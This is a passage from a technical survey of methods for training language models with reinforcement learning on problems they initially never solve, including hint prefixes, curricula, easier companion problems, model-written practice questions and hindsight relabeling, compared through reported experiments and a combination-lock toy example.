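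Their explanation is that a reasoning model rarely continues directly from where the prefix stops. It restates the given steps, checks them and sometimes backs up to try again, so an attempt with a prefix also passes through situations that an attempt without one might reach. Once the model can finish from those situations, an attempt without a prefix only has to reach one of them.

To test this, they changed the instruction to tell the model to use the prefix without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any of it. The model then solved more of the problems that came with a prefix, but its pass@32 fell on problems without one. On one problem they examined closely, the model trained with the normal instruction reused ideas from the prefix when solving the problem without it, while the model trained with the changed instruction used a different approach.

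I think there may be a simpler reason for the same result. GRPO adjusts the probabilities of tokens the model writes, not those of the prefix in the prompt. If the model restates the key idea in its own words and then passes, training reinforces the restatement along with the rest of the attempt. Under the silent instruction, the idea stays in the prompt, so training never makes the model more likely to write it. The experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from Qu and colleagues' account, and both could be true.

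### Who writes the help, and what ends it

POPE needs a written solution for every hard problem and never takes the help away. Other methods change one or both of these. In NuRL (Chen, Peng and colleagues, *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*, 2025), the learner writes its own hints. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (Zhu and Han, 2026) reveals part of a stronger model's solution and gradually reveals less, on a schedule called the Monotone Frontier Curriculum (MFC). In *AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model writes the help and withdraws it. *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) keeps fixed prefixes like POPE's but changes how the learner updates from them.

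| Method | Source of the help | When the learner gets it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Human-written solution | Guided copy of each hard problem | Nothing during training |
| NuRL | The learner, given the correct answer | After a whole group of bare attempts fails | A pass without help |
| MFC | Stronger model's solution | A random amount, up to a limit for each problem | Success with less help lowers the limit |
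| AutoScaffold | Stronger model that reads the training log | At most half of groups, for advice shared by a class of tasks | The stronger model's decision, every ten steps |
| Off-Context GRPO | Reference solution | Guided copy of each hard problem | Nothing, but the update discounts reliance on the help |

NuRL gives the model a question and its correct answer and asks it to explain why the answer is right. The model then turns the explanation into a general hint about the knowledge the problem requires, leaving out the answer and the detailed steps. During training, the model first makes eight attempts without the hint. If all fail, it makes eight more, seven with the hint and one without. Chen and colleagues start using hints only after ordinary GRPO has stopped improving the model.

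With self-written hints, NuRL beat GRPO across six test sets by an average of 1.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.8 points with Qwen3-4B. Hints from a stronger model, GPT-o4-mini, raised the Llama gain to 3.4 points. Self-written hints give small gains, but they require only an answer key, which the checker usually has. They would be useless on the lock, because no general knowledge makes one code more likely than another.

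Zhu and Han used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write step-by-step solutions to 147 competition problems that Qwen3-1.7B had failed 64 times each. Before training, at least one of Qwen3-1.7B's eight attempts at a problem passed 2.2% of the time with no help, 34.0% with a quarter of the solution, 53.6% with half, and 85.4% with all of it. Each problem therefore had a range of starting points, many of them moderately difficult.

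They compared three ways of using that range on 128 of the problems. The simplest mixed five levels of help evenly throughout training. An earlier method, AdaBack, searched for a suitable level for each problem, giving more help after failures and less after successes. The third, MFC, started with the full solution as the limit on help and gave a random number of solution steps up to that limit. If at least half the attempts passed with less help than the limit, the limit dropped to that level and never rose again. By the end of training, MFC gave no help on about 60% of its visits to problems, compared with 40% for AdaBack.

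MFC averaged 47.3% over nine benchmarks, AdaBack 45.8% and the even mixture 45.2%. GRPO trained on a general set of 2,000 problems scored 44.3%. On 22 separate problems that the untrained model had also failed to solve, MFC passed 31.8% of attempts and GRPO 23.9%.

Zhu and Han present this as a sixteenfold saving in data, but it didn't save computation. Each method trained for 1,200 steps on batches of 128 prompts, with eight attempts per prompt. MFC therefore made 9,600 attempts at each of its problems, while GRPO made about 600. With 9,600 attempts, a problem with a pass rate of one in 3,200 has a 95% chance of at least one pass without any help. Zhu and Han didn't run plain GRPO on the same 128 problems, so we can't tell how much the hints contributed. POPE's results suggest that such a run might have done quite well.

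Fine-tuning on the full teacher solutions raised the nine-benchmark average from 36.8% to 39.8%, a far smaller gain than the curricula produced. In POPE, by contrast, imitation was harmful. A likely reason for the difference is that another language model's step-by-step solution is easier to imitate than a terse human one.

AutoScaffold applies to a wider range of tasks. Every ten training steps, GPT-5.5 reads a selection of attempts, diagnoses recurring mistakes and rewrites the advice in the learner's prompts. AutoScaffold tests new advice for a class of tasks on held-out examples before using it. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, a 1.5-billion-parameter learner reached 93.9% without advice at test time, 7.2 points above the same training with no advice. In the mathematics experiments, GPT-5.5 also decided how much of a reference solution to show. With Qwen3-4B, AutoScaffold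 scored 1.4 points higher than GRPO, practically the same gain as SAGE, a method with hand-designed hint levels. These baselines were already strong, so the results are better evidence of faster or better learning than of help in getting a first passing attempt.

### What guided training optimizes

Suppose a share μ(s) of attempts begins at starting point s, and the learner passes from there with probability p(s). Training then maximizes

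J = Σ μ(s) p(s),

which is success averaged over the chosen starting points. The bare problem is only one of them. If a policy can succeed every time from every start, it is the best policy for both the average and the bare problem. A backward curriculum that finishes its withdrawal also ends up training on bare success alone, although the route it took may influence which solution it finds. POPE keeps half its weight on guided starts to the end.

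A toy case from Agrawal and colleagues shows how far the two aims can diverge. A learner can reason in two ways. The shortcut always works with the hint and never without it, while the robust method works with probability β in both cases. If the learner takes the shortcut with probability θ, then

bare success = (1 − θ)β,
guided success = θ + (1 − θ)β.

Bare success is highest when the learner never takes the shortcut, and guided success when it always does.

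Now suppose that a share w of attempts has the hint. Average success is then (1 − θ)β + wθ, which increases with θ whenever w is greater than β. If half the attempts have the hint, training favours the shortcut on any problem that the robust method solves less than half the time. If the robust method works only 5% of the time, more than 95% of attempts would have to lack the hint for training to favour it.

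The toy learner has to use the same θ with and without the hint, which makes the conflict as severe as possible. A language model can respond differently depending on whether its prompt contains a hint, so it could use the shortcut only when there is one. Guided training would then neither harm nor help its attempts without hints. It can help those attempts only if habits learned on guided problems carry over to problems without hints, and bad habits can carry over in the same way.

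Experiments do show that learners develop bad habits when the help is too strong or too frequent. The NuRL paper compared four kinds of hint, from general cues to the answer itself, and test accuracy fell as the hints revealed more. When the prompt included the correct answer, the model often learned to repeat it without doing the reasoning, despite an instruction not to accept the answer blindly. Similarly, if the lock displayed all six digits, a learner could pass every time by copying them and learn nothing about opening a lock with a blank display.

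Giving hints too often can also make training less effective than giving none. NuRL's Llama model scored about 53% on MATH-500 when every problem came with a hint, compared with 56.9% for GRPO without hints. It scored 58.0% when hints were given only on problems where every attempt had failed. In AutoScaffold, putting the shared advice in every prompt also reduced ALFWorld success below that of ordinary training, so Zhang and colleagues include it in at most half of the groups.

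These comparisons show that constant help can make the unaided learner worse, but not all of them show dependence, where the learner succeeds with the help and fails without it. Advice can also distract a learner or teach it a poor strategy. A fixed set of published skills left the ALFWorld learner 8.1 points below ordinary training, and bad advice would explain that gap just as well as dependence. POPE's silent instruction is better evidence of dependence, because success with guidance and success without it moved in opposite directions.

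### Correcting the update back to the bare problem

Off-Context GRPO tries to get useful attempts from the hint while still training for bare success. It uses importance weighting, which multiplies each guided attempt by

(probability of the attempt given the bare problem) / (probability of the attempt given the hint).

A solution gets a weight near one if the model might well have written it without the hint, and near zero if it would hardly ever have done so. With exact weights on whole attempts, the average update equals the gradient of the model's success rate without the hint.

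However, this weighting also brings back the original difficulty. Let p be the bare pass rate and q the guided one. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the average weight of a passing attempt is p/q. On the lock with five digits displayed, p is one in a million and q is one in ten, so a pass gets a weight of one in 100,000. The learner receives a tiny update about every ten attempts instead of a full one about every million, so its average progress per attempt is unchanged. As before, a larger learning rate could compensate if the model were training on this lock alone, but not if it were also training on thousands of other problems.

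Agrawal and colleagues point out that failed guided attempts still produce an update when p is near zero, but the average push of the failures also vanishes with p. Pushes average to zero over all bare attempts, so the average push of the failures is −p/(1 − p) times that of the passes. The two parts of their formula add up to exactly ∇p, however good the hint is.

The version they train is less strict, which is probably why it can learn. It computes a separate, clipped ratio for each token instead of multiplying the ratios over the whole attempt. If the learner on the lock copies the five displayed digits with certainty and guesses the last, the ratio is 0.1 for each copied digit and 1 for the guess. A pass therefore reinforces the guess at full strength and each copied digit at a tenth of that. With steps of size one, about two dozen passes would raise the probability of producing a copied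 digit without the display to 90%. This update is closer to cautious imitation than to the exact gradient of bare success.

Some correction seems necessary if the update treats guided attempts as answers to the problem alone. When Agrawal and colleagues did this without correction weights, the updates grew very large and the reward collapsed. POPE avoids this by computing its updates with the hint still in the prompt.

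For the main comparison, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 595 problems that it had failed 64 times, using their own implementations of the competing methods. Over three seeds, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 27.8% with GRPO, 30.3% with POPE and 31.7% with Off-Context GRPO. On the hard training problems, without hints, POPE and Off-Context GRPO performed about equally, at 6.8% and 6.2%, compared with 1.0% for GRPO.

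With a 3-billion-parameter model, Off-Context GRPO again had the best benchmark average, at 25.2%, compared with 24.0% for POPE and 23.5% for GRPO. But it passed only 1.3% of attempts at the bare training problems, while POPE passed 6.1%. Two other uncorrected methods, PrefixRL and BREAD, scored slightly below GRPO on the benchmarks but passed more than 4% of attempts at those problems.

Agrawal and colleagues attribute the uncorrected methods' weaker benchmark scores to optimizing guided success, which they say small models can't transfer to bare problems. The training scores don't fit that account very well, since the correction is supposed to improve bare success on those problems, and the uncorrected methods did better at it. The 3-billion-parameter results come from a single seed. If they hold up, the correction may help on benchmarks because it changes the model less and so disturbs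 its other abilities less, though the model also learns less from the hard problems.

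## Can easier problems lead up to an unsolved one?

A trainer who has no solution to show the learner can still add easier problems to the training set, hoping that practice on them will help the learner solve the hard one. The hard problem and its checker don't change, and the extra information comes from the easier problems' checkers.

Suppose a second lock has a three-digit code that matches the first three digits of the six-digit code. The learner opens the short lock after about 1,000 attempts on average, then needs about 1,000 more to find the last three digits of the long one. That makes roughly 2,000 attempts instead of a million. As before, this assumes that the learner permanently remembers the digits after one pass. If the short lock has an unrelated code and the learner can tell the two locks apart, the long one still takes a million attempts after the short one is open.

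Extra locks in between shorten the search further. With locks of two, four and six digits, each stage takes about 100 attempts, for a total of about 300. With one lock for every length from one to six, the total is 60, the same as for the backward curriculum. The trainer doesn't have to put the locks in order. A learner that faces one of the six at random on each attempt needs about 360 attempts, because only one attempt in six goes to the shortest lock it hasn't yet opened.

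### When does practice on one problem help another?

Training on a mixture climbs the weighted average Σ wᵢ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the pass rate on problem i and wᵢ is its share of the attempts. A small step of size η changes the hard problem's pass rate p_h by about

η Σ wᵢ (∇pᵢ · ∇p_h).

The dot product is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. An easier problem therefore helps if the changes that raise its pass rate also raise the hard problem's, even if the two problems look very different. Easier problems are unlikely to help with the unlearnable problems described earlier, whose gradients didn't resemble those of any other problem.

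The effect can also change from helpful to harmful during training, so an early measurement may show only the benefit. Suppose the learner uses a single policy for both locks, and their codes share only the first digit. As the learner picks up the short code, the long lock's first digit becomes more likely, but its correct second and third digits become less likely. The gain is larger at first, and the pass rate on the long lock rises to 1.8 times its starting value when each digit of the short code has a probability of one third. It then falls, reaching a ninth of its starting value when each digit of the short code has a probability of 90%.

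### Star graphs

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tried adding easier problems when a small model couldn't solve a path-finding puzzle. The puzzle is a star-shaped graph with several chains of nodes branching out from a centre node. The prompt lists the connections and names the centre and the far end of one branch. The model must write the path between them, and the checker compares its answer with the true path.

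Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct earned no reward during training on the hard version, Degree-10-Path-10, which has ten branches of length ten. Picking a branch at random and copying it out correctly would pass one time in ten, so choosing the wrong branch can't have been the model's only mistake.

Prakash and Buvanesh first tried four training methods on the hard graphs alone. One was Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. When all five attempts in a group fail, each one's reward equals the group's average, so the advantages are all zero.

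VinePPO looks more promising, because it gives each step of an attempt its own advantage. The model writes three fresh continuations from the point just before a step and three from the point just after it. The share that pass is an estimate of each point's value, and the step's advantage is

value after the step − value before the step.

If none of the continuations pass, this difference is zero. The method can divide the credit for a success more precisely among the steps, but only if some attempts succeed.

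The third method, Rewarding Progress, uses the same difference, but a separate policy, called the prover, writes the continuations. The method adds the result to the ordinary advantage. The prover is usually the original model taking the best of four tries, and it never passed either. The fourth method, best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, maximizes the chance that at least one of N attempts passes, much like the pass@k objectives discussed earlier.

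All four methods stayed at a pass rate of zero. The two that need continuations took about five times as long per update, so Prakash and Buvanesh ran them for about five times as long, but the results were no better. A mistake in the code is unlikely to explain this, because all four methods solved Degree-3-Path-3, a small version on which the model started with a pass rate of about 20%.

The best-of-N method also damaged the model. It puts a large weight on failed attempts when failure is nearly certain, and the resulting updates made the model repeat the same characters. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model prevented this, but no attempts passed.

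Prakash and Buvanesh then gave Rewarding Progress two provers that could solve about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. The step advantages were now nonzero about 50% and 60% of the time, but the learner still failed, and its answers often turned into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too different from the learner. A step that helps a capable prover succeed may not help a weak learner.

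By contrast, ordinary Dr. GRPO solved the task once half the training graphs were Degree-5-Path-5, which have five branches of length five. Even a model trained only on these smaller graphs, the weaker of the two provers, solved about 65% of the hard graphs.

Two other kinds of easy graph didn't help. Prakash and Buvanesh mixed the hard graphs with either Degree-2-Path-5 graphs, which have two branches, or Degree-5-Path-2 graphs, whose branches have length two. In both cases the average reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half and failed the rest. The model that practiced on two-branch graphs often explored only two branches before answering. With the shorter branches, it looked up the answer directly in the list of connections and showed no sign of backtracking.

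Stopping after two branches can't fully explain the first failure. A model that followed two of the ten branches correctly would find the right one 20% of the time, which is often enough to learn from. The model probably also couldn't follow the longer branches reliably.

Finally, Prakash and Buvanesh mixed all four kinds of graph in equal parts. The average training reward reached 1.0, and the model began to solve hard graphs that weren't in the training set. They recommend adding problems of every available difficulty, since it is hard to predict which level will help. Their mixture included the Degree-5-Path-5 graphs that had worked on their own, so the result shows only that the unhelpful graphs did no lasting harm. It also comes from one puzzle and one 1.5-billion-parameter model.

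### Why did easy problems slow learning elsewhere?

In the POPE experiments, mixing in easy mathematics problems held back progress on hard ones. But Qu and colleagues' model could already learn from the hard problems alone. The star-graph learner made no progress on hard graphs alone, so any progress with the mixture was an improvement.

Adding easy problems leaves a smaller share of attempts for the hard ones. If the easy problems take half the attempts, training on them has to double the pass rate on the hard problems just to keep the first passes coming as often as before. With 1,000 easy problems and 256 hard ones, it has to raise that rate almost fivefold. Such an increase is demanding when attempts at the hard problems already pass now and then, but modest when a pass would otherwise take millions of attempts.

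Other results in mathematics fit this account. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) took problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had failed 128 times, trained the model on half of them and tested it on the other half. Training on the hard problems alone raised pass@1 on the test half only from 0.3% to 0.5%. Adding the 6,750 problems of the MATH training set, a general collection of competition problems not chosen to match the hard ones, raised it to 2.7%.

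The two studies also measured different things. POPE's slowdown appeared on the hard problems in its training set, while Sundaram and colleagues tested on hard problems the model hadn't trained on. On AIME 2025, which was also outside POPE's training set, the model scored about 12 points higher after training on the hard set plus 1,000 easy problems than on the hard set alone. So easy problems can improve a model's general ability while slowing its progress on particular hard problems, which resolves much of the apparent conflict between the studies.

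Similarity between problems also matters, but a shared topic or format is not enough. All the star graphs had the same format, yet two of the three easier kinds failed. Unlike those two, Degree-5-Path-5 requires a learner to follow a fairly long branch, abandon it if it is wrong, and try several others, and the same procedure solves the larger graph. In POPE's small experiment with single problems, a related companion problem worked better than an unrelated one. Equally difficult problems can also differ in usefulness. In DELTA, a study of programming tasks described in a later section, two equally hard curricula had opposite results.

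### How large can the steps be?

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses mathematically how progress spreads from easy to hard problems in a mixture. In its task, the prompt gives a starting state and a list of L operations. The model must apply the operations in order, and the checker tests only the final state. The model can already carry out any single operation, so training only has to teach it which one to look up at each step.

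Let Δ be the probability of the correct next state minus the probability of a typical wrong one, and let d be the number of possible states. Under the conditions of their proof, a problem with L steps has

pass rate ≈ 1/d + (1 − 1/d) Δ^L,

and the gradient that sharpens the lookup is proportional to

Δ^L (1 − Δ).

The term 1/d is the chance of a lucky final answer. The factor Δ^L is there because every step has to be right, and it makes the gradient negligible on long problems while the learner is still unreliable. The factor 1 − Δ makes the gradient fade again as the learner approaches perfection. Here is the value of Δ^L (1 − Δ) for three lengths:

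| Δ | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.000015 | about 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0086 | 0.0064 |

At first, only the five-step problems produce a noticeable gradient. As training on them raises Δ to 0.9, the 15-step problems begin to contribute, and by 0.99 the 45-step problems contribute about two thirds as much as the five-step ones. The table understates the difficulty because it uses the same Δ for every length. In the model Huang and colleagues analyse, Δ is lower on longer problems, where more operations compete for attention.

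They prove that progress depends on the ratio between one problem length and the next. If the ratio is moderate, the longer problems start to produce a useful gradient while the shorter ones are still producing one, and progress is steady. If the ratio is very large, the shorter problems are almost perfectly solved before the longer ones begin to pass, so training plateaus for a long time and then improves suddenly. In the theory, the plateau ends because the short problems keep slowly improving the same lookup skill, but a real training run may stop before then.

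Small simulations followed this pattern. When all the problems in a run had the same length, the learner solved five-step problems but stalled on problems of 15 and 45 steps. When a run mixed lengths of 5, 15 and 45, the learner improved on each length in turn, from shortest to longest. When a run mixed only 5 and 35, the success rate on the longer problems stayed near zero throughout.

Huang and colleagues then trained language models to multiply two numbers of equal length. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct quickly learned to multiply three-digit or four-digit numbers, but when it trained on five-digit numbers alone, its accuracy was still zero after 1,000 updates. They also compared training on every length from three to nine digits with training on only three, six and nine. The model trained on every length learned progressively longer numbers and made some headway on nine-digit ones, but without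 the intermediate lengths, accuracy on nine-digit problems stayed at zero. Nine-digit problems made up only one seventh of the examples in the full mixture, compared with one third in the other, so extra practice on them can't explain the difference.

A second model, Qwen3-4B-Base, behaved similarly, but the comparison is less controlled. The smooth mixture used for this model ended at 10 digits and the gapped one at 18, so the gapped mixture also contained a much harder problem.

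The star graphs fit the theory in one respect. Going from Degree-5-Path-5 to the hard version doubles both the number of branches and their length, while going from either of the two unhelpful kinds of graph multiplies one of these by five. But the model's written reasoning suggests that it learned the wrong method on the unhelpful graphs. The theory can't account for this because its problems differ only in length, so every easy problem exercises the whole skill that the hard ones need. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that hard problems may also need rare skills that the easy ones never use. The lock is such a case, because practice on the first three digits doesn't reveal the fourth.

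### Practice problems written by a model

A trainer may have no suitable easier problems. Sundaram and colleagues propose SOAR, a method in which a model writes its own. Two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct act as teacher and student. The teacher never sees the hard problems. It responds to a fixed prompt by writing mathematics questions and answers, and it earns reward only if practising on them makes the student better at the hard problems.

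In each round, the teacher writes four sets of 64 questions. Four students train on each set for ten short updates and then attempt 64 of the hard training problems. The set's reward is

the trained student's accuracy − the starting student's accuracy,

averaged over the four students. Reinforcement learning then makes the teacher more likely to write questions like those in the better sets. When the average reward over three rounds exceeds 0.01, a student trained on the best set becomes the new starting point, and the program saves that set. The threshold amounts to about two thirds of one problem out of 64, so the teacher is learning from very small differences.

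The teacher's reward is also sparse. If none of its sets help any student, all four rewards are zero and the teacher doesn't improve either. This would nearly always happen with the lock. Only one in 1,000 random three-digit practice codes matches the start of the real code, and even then the student opens the real lock only once in 1,000 attempts. The combined odds are one in a million, the same as guessing the whole code at random, so inventing the practice lock gains nothing. The teacher has a better chance in mathematics, because it was trained on a lot of mathematics and can often write a useful exercise for a kind of problem it can't solve.

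To test the questions, Sundaram and colleagues trained fresh students on the saved sets together with the hard training problems. The table gives percentages on held-out hard problems from MATH and HARP, two collections of competition problems.

| Added to the hard problems | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@32 | HARP, pass@1 | HARP, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 8.2 |
| Questions from a "learnability" teacher | 1.0 | 14.1 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
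| SOAR's saved questions | 1.7 | 18.9 | 0.7 | 12.3 |
| 128 real MATH questions | 2.1 | 21.8 | 0.6 | 11.9 |
| 6,750 real MATH questions | 2.7 | 22.0 | 1.7 | 16.2 |

SOAR's questions roughly doubled pass@32 on MATH, but a random sample of 128 existing problems did slightly better. SOAR is therefore most useful where nobody has a stock of easier problems. One SOAR run used 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, which is 16 to 20 times the GPU time of an ordinary training run. Sundaram and colleagues also gave the run trained only on hard problems four times as many attempts per problem, which raised its pass@32 on MATH to 12.4%, but that run still used much less compute than SOAR.

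The "learnability" teacher in the table earns reward for a question's difficulty instead of for the student's progress. If the student passes a share s of 32 attempts at a question, the teacher receives

1 − s if s is above zero, and 0 if s is zero.

This reward favours questions that the student rarely solves, although Sundaram and colleagues describe it as a reward for moderate difficulty. A question that the student solves once in 32 attempts earns 0.97, while one solved half the time earns 0.5. More importantly, the reward doesn't depend on the hard problems. A learnability teacher on the lock could go on for ever inventing practice codes that are difficult for the student but unrelated to the real code.

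The learnability teachers drifted in this way, at least somewhat. Sundaram and colleagues estimated that a set of 128 questions contained about 35 distinct ideas when the untrained model wrote it, 32 to 35 when SOAR's teachers did, and 11 when the learnability teachers did. One of the three learnability teachers wrote questions that improved students' results little or not at all on every test set. The other two sometimes wrote very effective questions, and with only three teachers it is hard to say how often such a failure would happen.

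Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, rated 65% of SOAR's saved questions as well posed but only 32.8% of their answers as correct. The learnability teachers' answers were correct 55.5% of the time, yet their questions helped less than SOAR's. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that a question's structure matters more than whether its answer is correct.

The evidence for that is fairly weak, because the two kinds of teacher also differed greatly in the variety of their questions, which could explain the result by itself. Questions with wrong answers may also have neither helped nor hurt much. If the student never produces the teacher's wrong answer, all its attempts fail, and the question has almost no effect on training. The correct third of the questions quite possibly produced most of the effect. Comparing the correctly and incorrectly answered questions within one set would help settle this.

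Theorem proving avoids the problem of wrong answers because a formal proof checker can check a proof of any statement without an answer key. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, takes advantage of this. According to Sundaram and colleagues, a language model writes variations on the theorem AlphaProof is trying to prove, and AlphaProof trains on these as a natural curriculum before returning to the original. The variations can closely resemble the original because the language model can read the theorem's statement, whereas a lock has no statement on which to base variations.

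### The same problem with fewer possible answers

A trainer who knows the answer to a hard problem can make that answer easier to guess, instead of looking for a different problem. *Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) rewrites each problem in three easier forms. Two are multiple-choice questions, with four or ten options. The third, called a cloze question, shows part of the answer, such as "1_ _" for 101. The model always has to write out the full answer, even to a multiple-choice question.

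The four-choice version of the lock problem shows four codes, one of them correct, so a quarter of attempts pass. If the learner remembers the correct code, it can then open the lock without the list, but if it has only learned to choose from a list, its chance of passing without one returns to one in a million.

Guessing is also a serious concern on real problems. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed each problem 64 times, and on the four-choice versions it scored 33.8%, compared with 25% for random guessing. If it worked out some answers and guessed at random on the rest, it solved only about 12% of the questions, and roughly two thirds of its passing attempts were lucky. Training on the lucky attempts reinforces whatever reasoning came before the guess.

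Chen and colleagues checked for transfer by fine-tuning the model on its own passing solutions to the easier forms, then testing it on the original problems. Accuracy was 11.1% after training on four-choice questions, 15.5% after ten-choice questions and 18.9% after cloze questions, so forms closer to the original transferred better. But training and testing used the same problems with the same answers, so the model may have remembered some of the answers.

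On problems outside the training set, a single form hardly helped. The untrained model scored 15.7% on hard problems from OmniMATH, a collection of olympiad problems. Fine-tuning on four-choice questions gave 14.8%, cloze questions gave 16.2%, and the two together gave 18.4%. Chen and colleagues conclude that variety is essential. Combining the original problems with just one of the two forms gave about 12.5%, which is harder to interpret because it is below the untrained model's score.

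The full method, Cog-DRIFT, uses reinforcement learning with a separate curriculum for each problem. Every problem starts in its four-choice form. When at least half the attempts pass, the program moves that problem on to ten choices, then to the cloze form and finally to the original. A model trained with this curriculum kept improving on OmniMATH after one trained on a fixed, equal mixture of all four forms had levelled off.

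On hard problems where none of 64 attempts had passed, Cog-DRIFT reached 10.1% with Qwen and 8.6% with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Plain GRPO on the hard problems reached 6.4% with Qwen and stayed at zero with Llama. NuRL, with its self-written hints, reached 7.7% with Qwen and 1.4% with Llama. Qwen's gain under plain GRPO may have come from occasional passes, though Chen and colleagues also mention that Qwen models sometimes improve even with uninformative rewards.

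Cog-DRIFT scored an average of 4.7 points above the next-best method with Qwen and 3.2 points above it with Llama across six test sets. Qwen's largest gain over its untrained score was 12.4 points on GPQA, a science test. GPQA is normally multiple-choice, so practice with the format may have contributed. Qwen gained 4.8 points on AIME 2024 and lost 1.4 on AIME 2025.

Their search for hard problems also turned up many that no learner could have solved. Of 8,922 problems with no pass in 64 attempts, GPT-5.4 judged only 5,922 to be complete and answerable. Some of the others referred to missing figures. When Chen and colleagues kept only problems for which at least two of three GPT-5.4 solutions matched the answer key, 958 were left. That filter must also have removed some sound problems that were too hard for GPT-5.4. Still, the results suggest that a trainer should check that the hard problems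 are sound before creating easier ones that lead up to them.

### What a mixture rewards

Training on a mixture maximizes average success across its problems, so the hard problem counts only for its share. The star-graph runs that stalled at 0.5 show how this can go wrong. A learner that solves every easy graph and no hard ones has the same average as one that solves half of each, and learning to solve only the easy graphs is much easier. Until the learner can also solve hard problems, most of its reward comes from the easy ones.

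Removing the easy problems part-way through training makes the hard ones the sole objective again. For MATH, Sundaram and colleagues trained students on practice questions for 64 updates and then on hard problems only, which worked better than mixing the two throughout. On HARP and OlympiadBench, the same switch produced an early jump in accuracy followed by a sharp fall, so they kept the practice questions to the end for those datasets. Cog-DRIFT switches one problem at a time, with the advantage that a problem loses its easier form only after the model has shown it can handle that form. But if the model never reaches 50% accuracy on a problem, the problem stays in its easier form and the model continues to earn reward for choosing among options.

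A teacher adds a second objective, and the student practises whatever earns the teacher its reward. SOAR ties that reward to accuracy on real hard problems, which leaves less room for drift than rewarding learnability does. The teacher could still specialize in the particular problems that determine its reward. The results show little sign of this, since questions from the HARP runs also raised pass@32 on hard OlympiadBench problems from 6.9% to 12.0%.

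Rewarding a teacher for a student's measured progress is not always safe, however. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which trains models to tutor a simulated student, finds that such a reward can favour either teaching or giving away answers, depending on how progress is measured. If SOAR's teacher could see the hard problems, it could raise the student's score by setting those problems as practice and including the answers. Sundaram and colleagues hide the problems from the teacher and test the final students on hard problems that were not used to calculate the teacher's reward.

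## Can a failed attempt be counted as a success at another goal?

Hindsight relabeling makes easier problems out of the learner's own failed attempts. Suppose a robot is meant to push a box to the left edge of a table but pushes it to the right edge. The attempt fails, but the same movements would have been correct if the goal had been the right edge. If the training program changes the recorded goal to "right edge", the learner has a success to learn from. Relabeling changes the goal after an attempt, unlike guided starts, which change the prompt beforehand. It uses extra information about the outcome of the attempt, which a bare "fail" doesn't include.

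### Hindsight Experience Replay

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, introduced the method that most later work builds on. The policy receives a goal as part of its input, along with the current state, so one network can learn to reach many goals. Training repeats five steps:

1. The program picks a goal and a starting state, and the learner makes an attempt.
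2. The program stores each step of the attempt in a memory called a replay buffer. A record holds the state, the action, the next state, the goal and the reward.
3. It stores the same steps again with a different goal, such as the state in which the attempt ended.
4. It recalculates the rewards for the new goal. A step that reaches the goal earns 0 and any other step earns −1, so the relabeled copy always contains a success.
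5. It trains the learner on a random sample of records, both original and relabeled.

Training on these records requires an off-policy method, meaning one that can learn from actions chosen by a different policy or for a different goal. Q-learning is such a method. It estimates Q(s, a, g), the total future reward for taking action a in state s when the goal is g, by moving the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′, g).

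Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next action a′, and γ is a discount factor, usually just below one. The formula doesn't depend on why the learner chose action a. The goal affects which action the learner picks but not what that action does to the box, so a push aimed at the left edge is also evidence about how to reach the right edge. GRPO is less flexible because it is designed for attempts made by a recent version of the policy at the same prompt.

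### Flipping bits and pushing boxes

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried the method on a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the learner has n flips to turn a random starting row into a random target row. Suppose the row is 000, the target is 111, and the learner flips the first bit, the third, and then the first again. It ends at 001 and earns −1 for every flip. Changing the target to 001 raises the last flip's reward to 0, which shows that flipping the first bit is right when the row is 101 and the target is 001. Q-learning can combine steps from different attempts into a shorter route, so the learner doesn't have to copy the wasted flips.

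A deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network) solved the task only up to 13 bits without relabeling, but easily solved it up to 50 bits with relabeling. An attempt of 13 flips visits at most 13 of the 8,192 possible rows, so random flipping finds the target at best about once in 630 attempts. With 50 bits, it finds the target at best about once in 20 trillion attempts. Relabeling can work at that size because one rule, flipping any bit that differs from the target, is correct for every target, including those the learner has never reached.

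The limit of 13 bits probably depends on the set-up. In *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017), a plain deep Q-network learned nothing even with 8 bits. Random flipping should find an 8-bit target every few dozen attempts if each attempt has about as many flips as the row has bits, so the rarity of success can't be the only reason the network failed. With relabeling, the same network learned the task at both 8 and 16 bits.

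In the robot experiments, a simulated arm had to push a box to a target position, hit a puck so it slid to a target beyond the arm's reach, and lift a box to a target in the air. An attempt passed if the object finished within 7 centimetres of the target, or 20 for the puck. The basic learner, an off-policy method for continuous movements, solved none of the three tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states led to some progress, but only on the puck task. With relabeling, the learner solved all three almost perfectly.

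The choice of substitute goal mattered most for sliding. For each step, the best version picked four or eight positions that the puck reached later in the same attempt, and only this version came close to solving the task. Goals drawn from all of training worked much less well.

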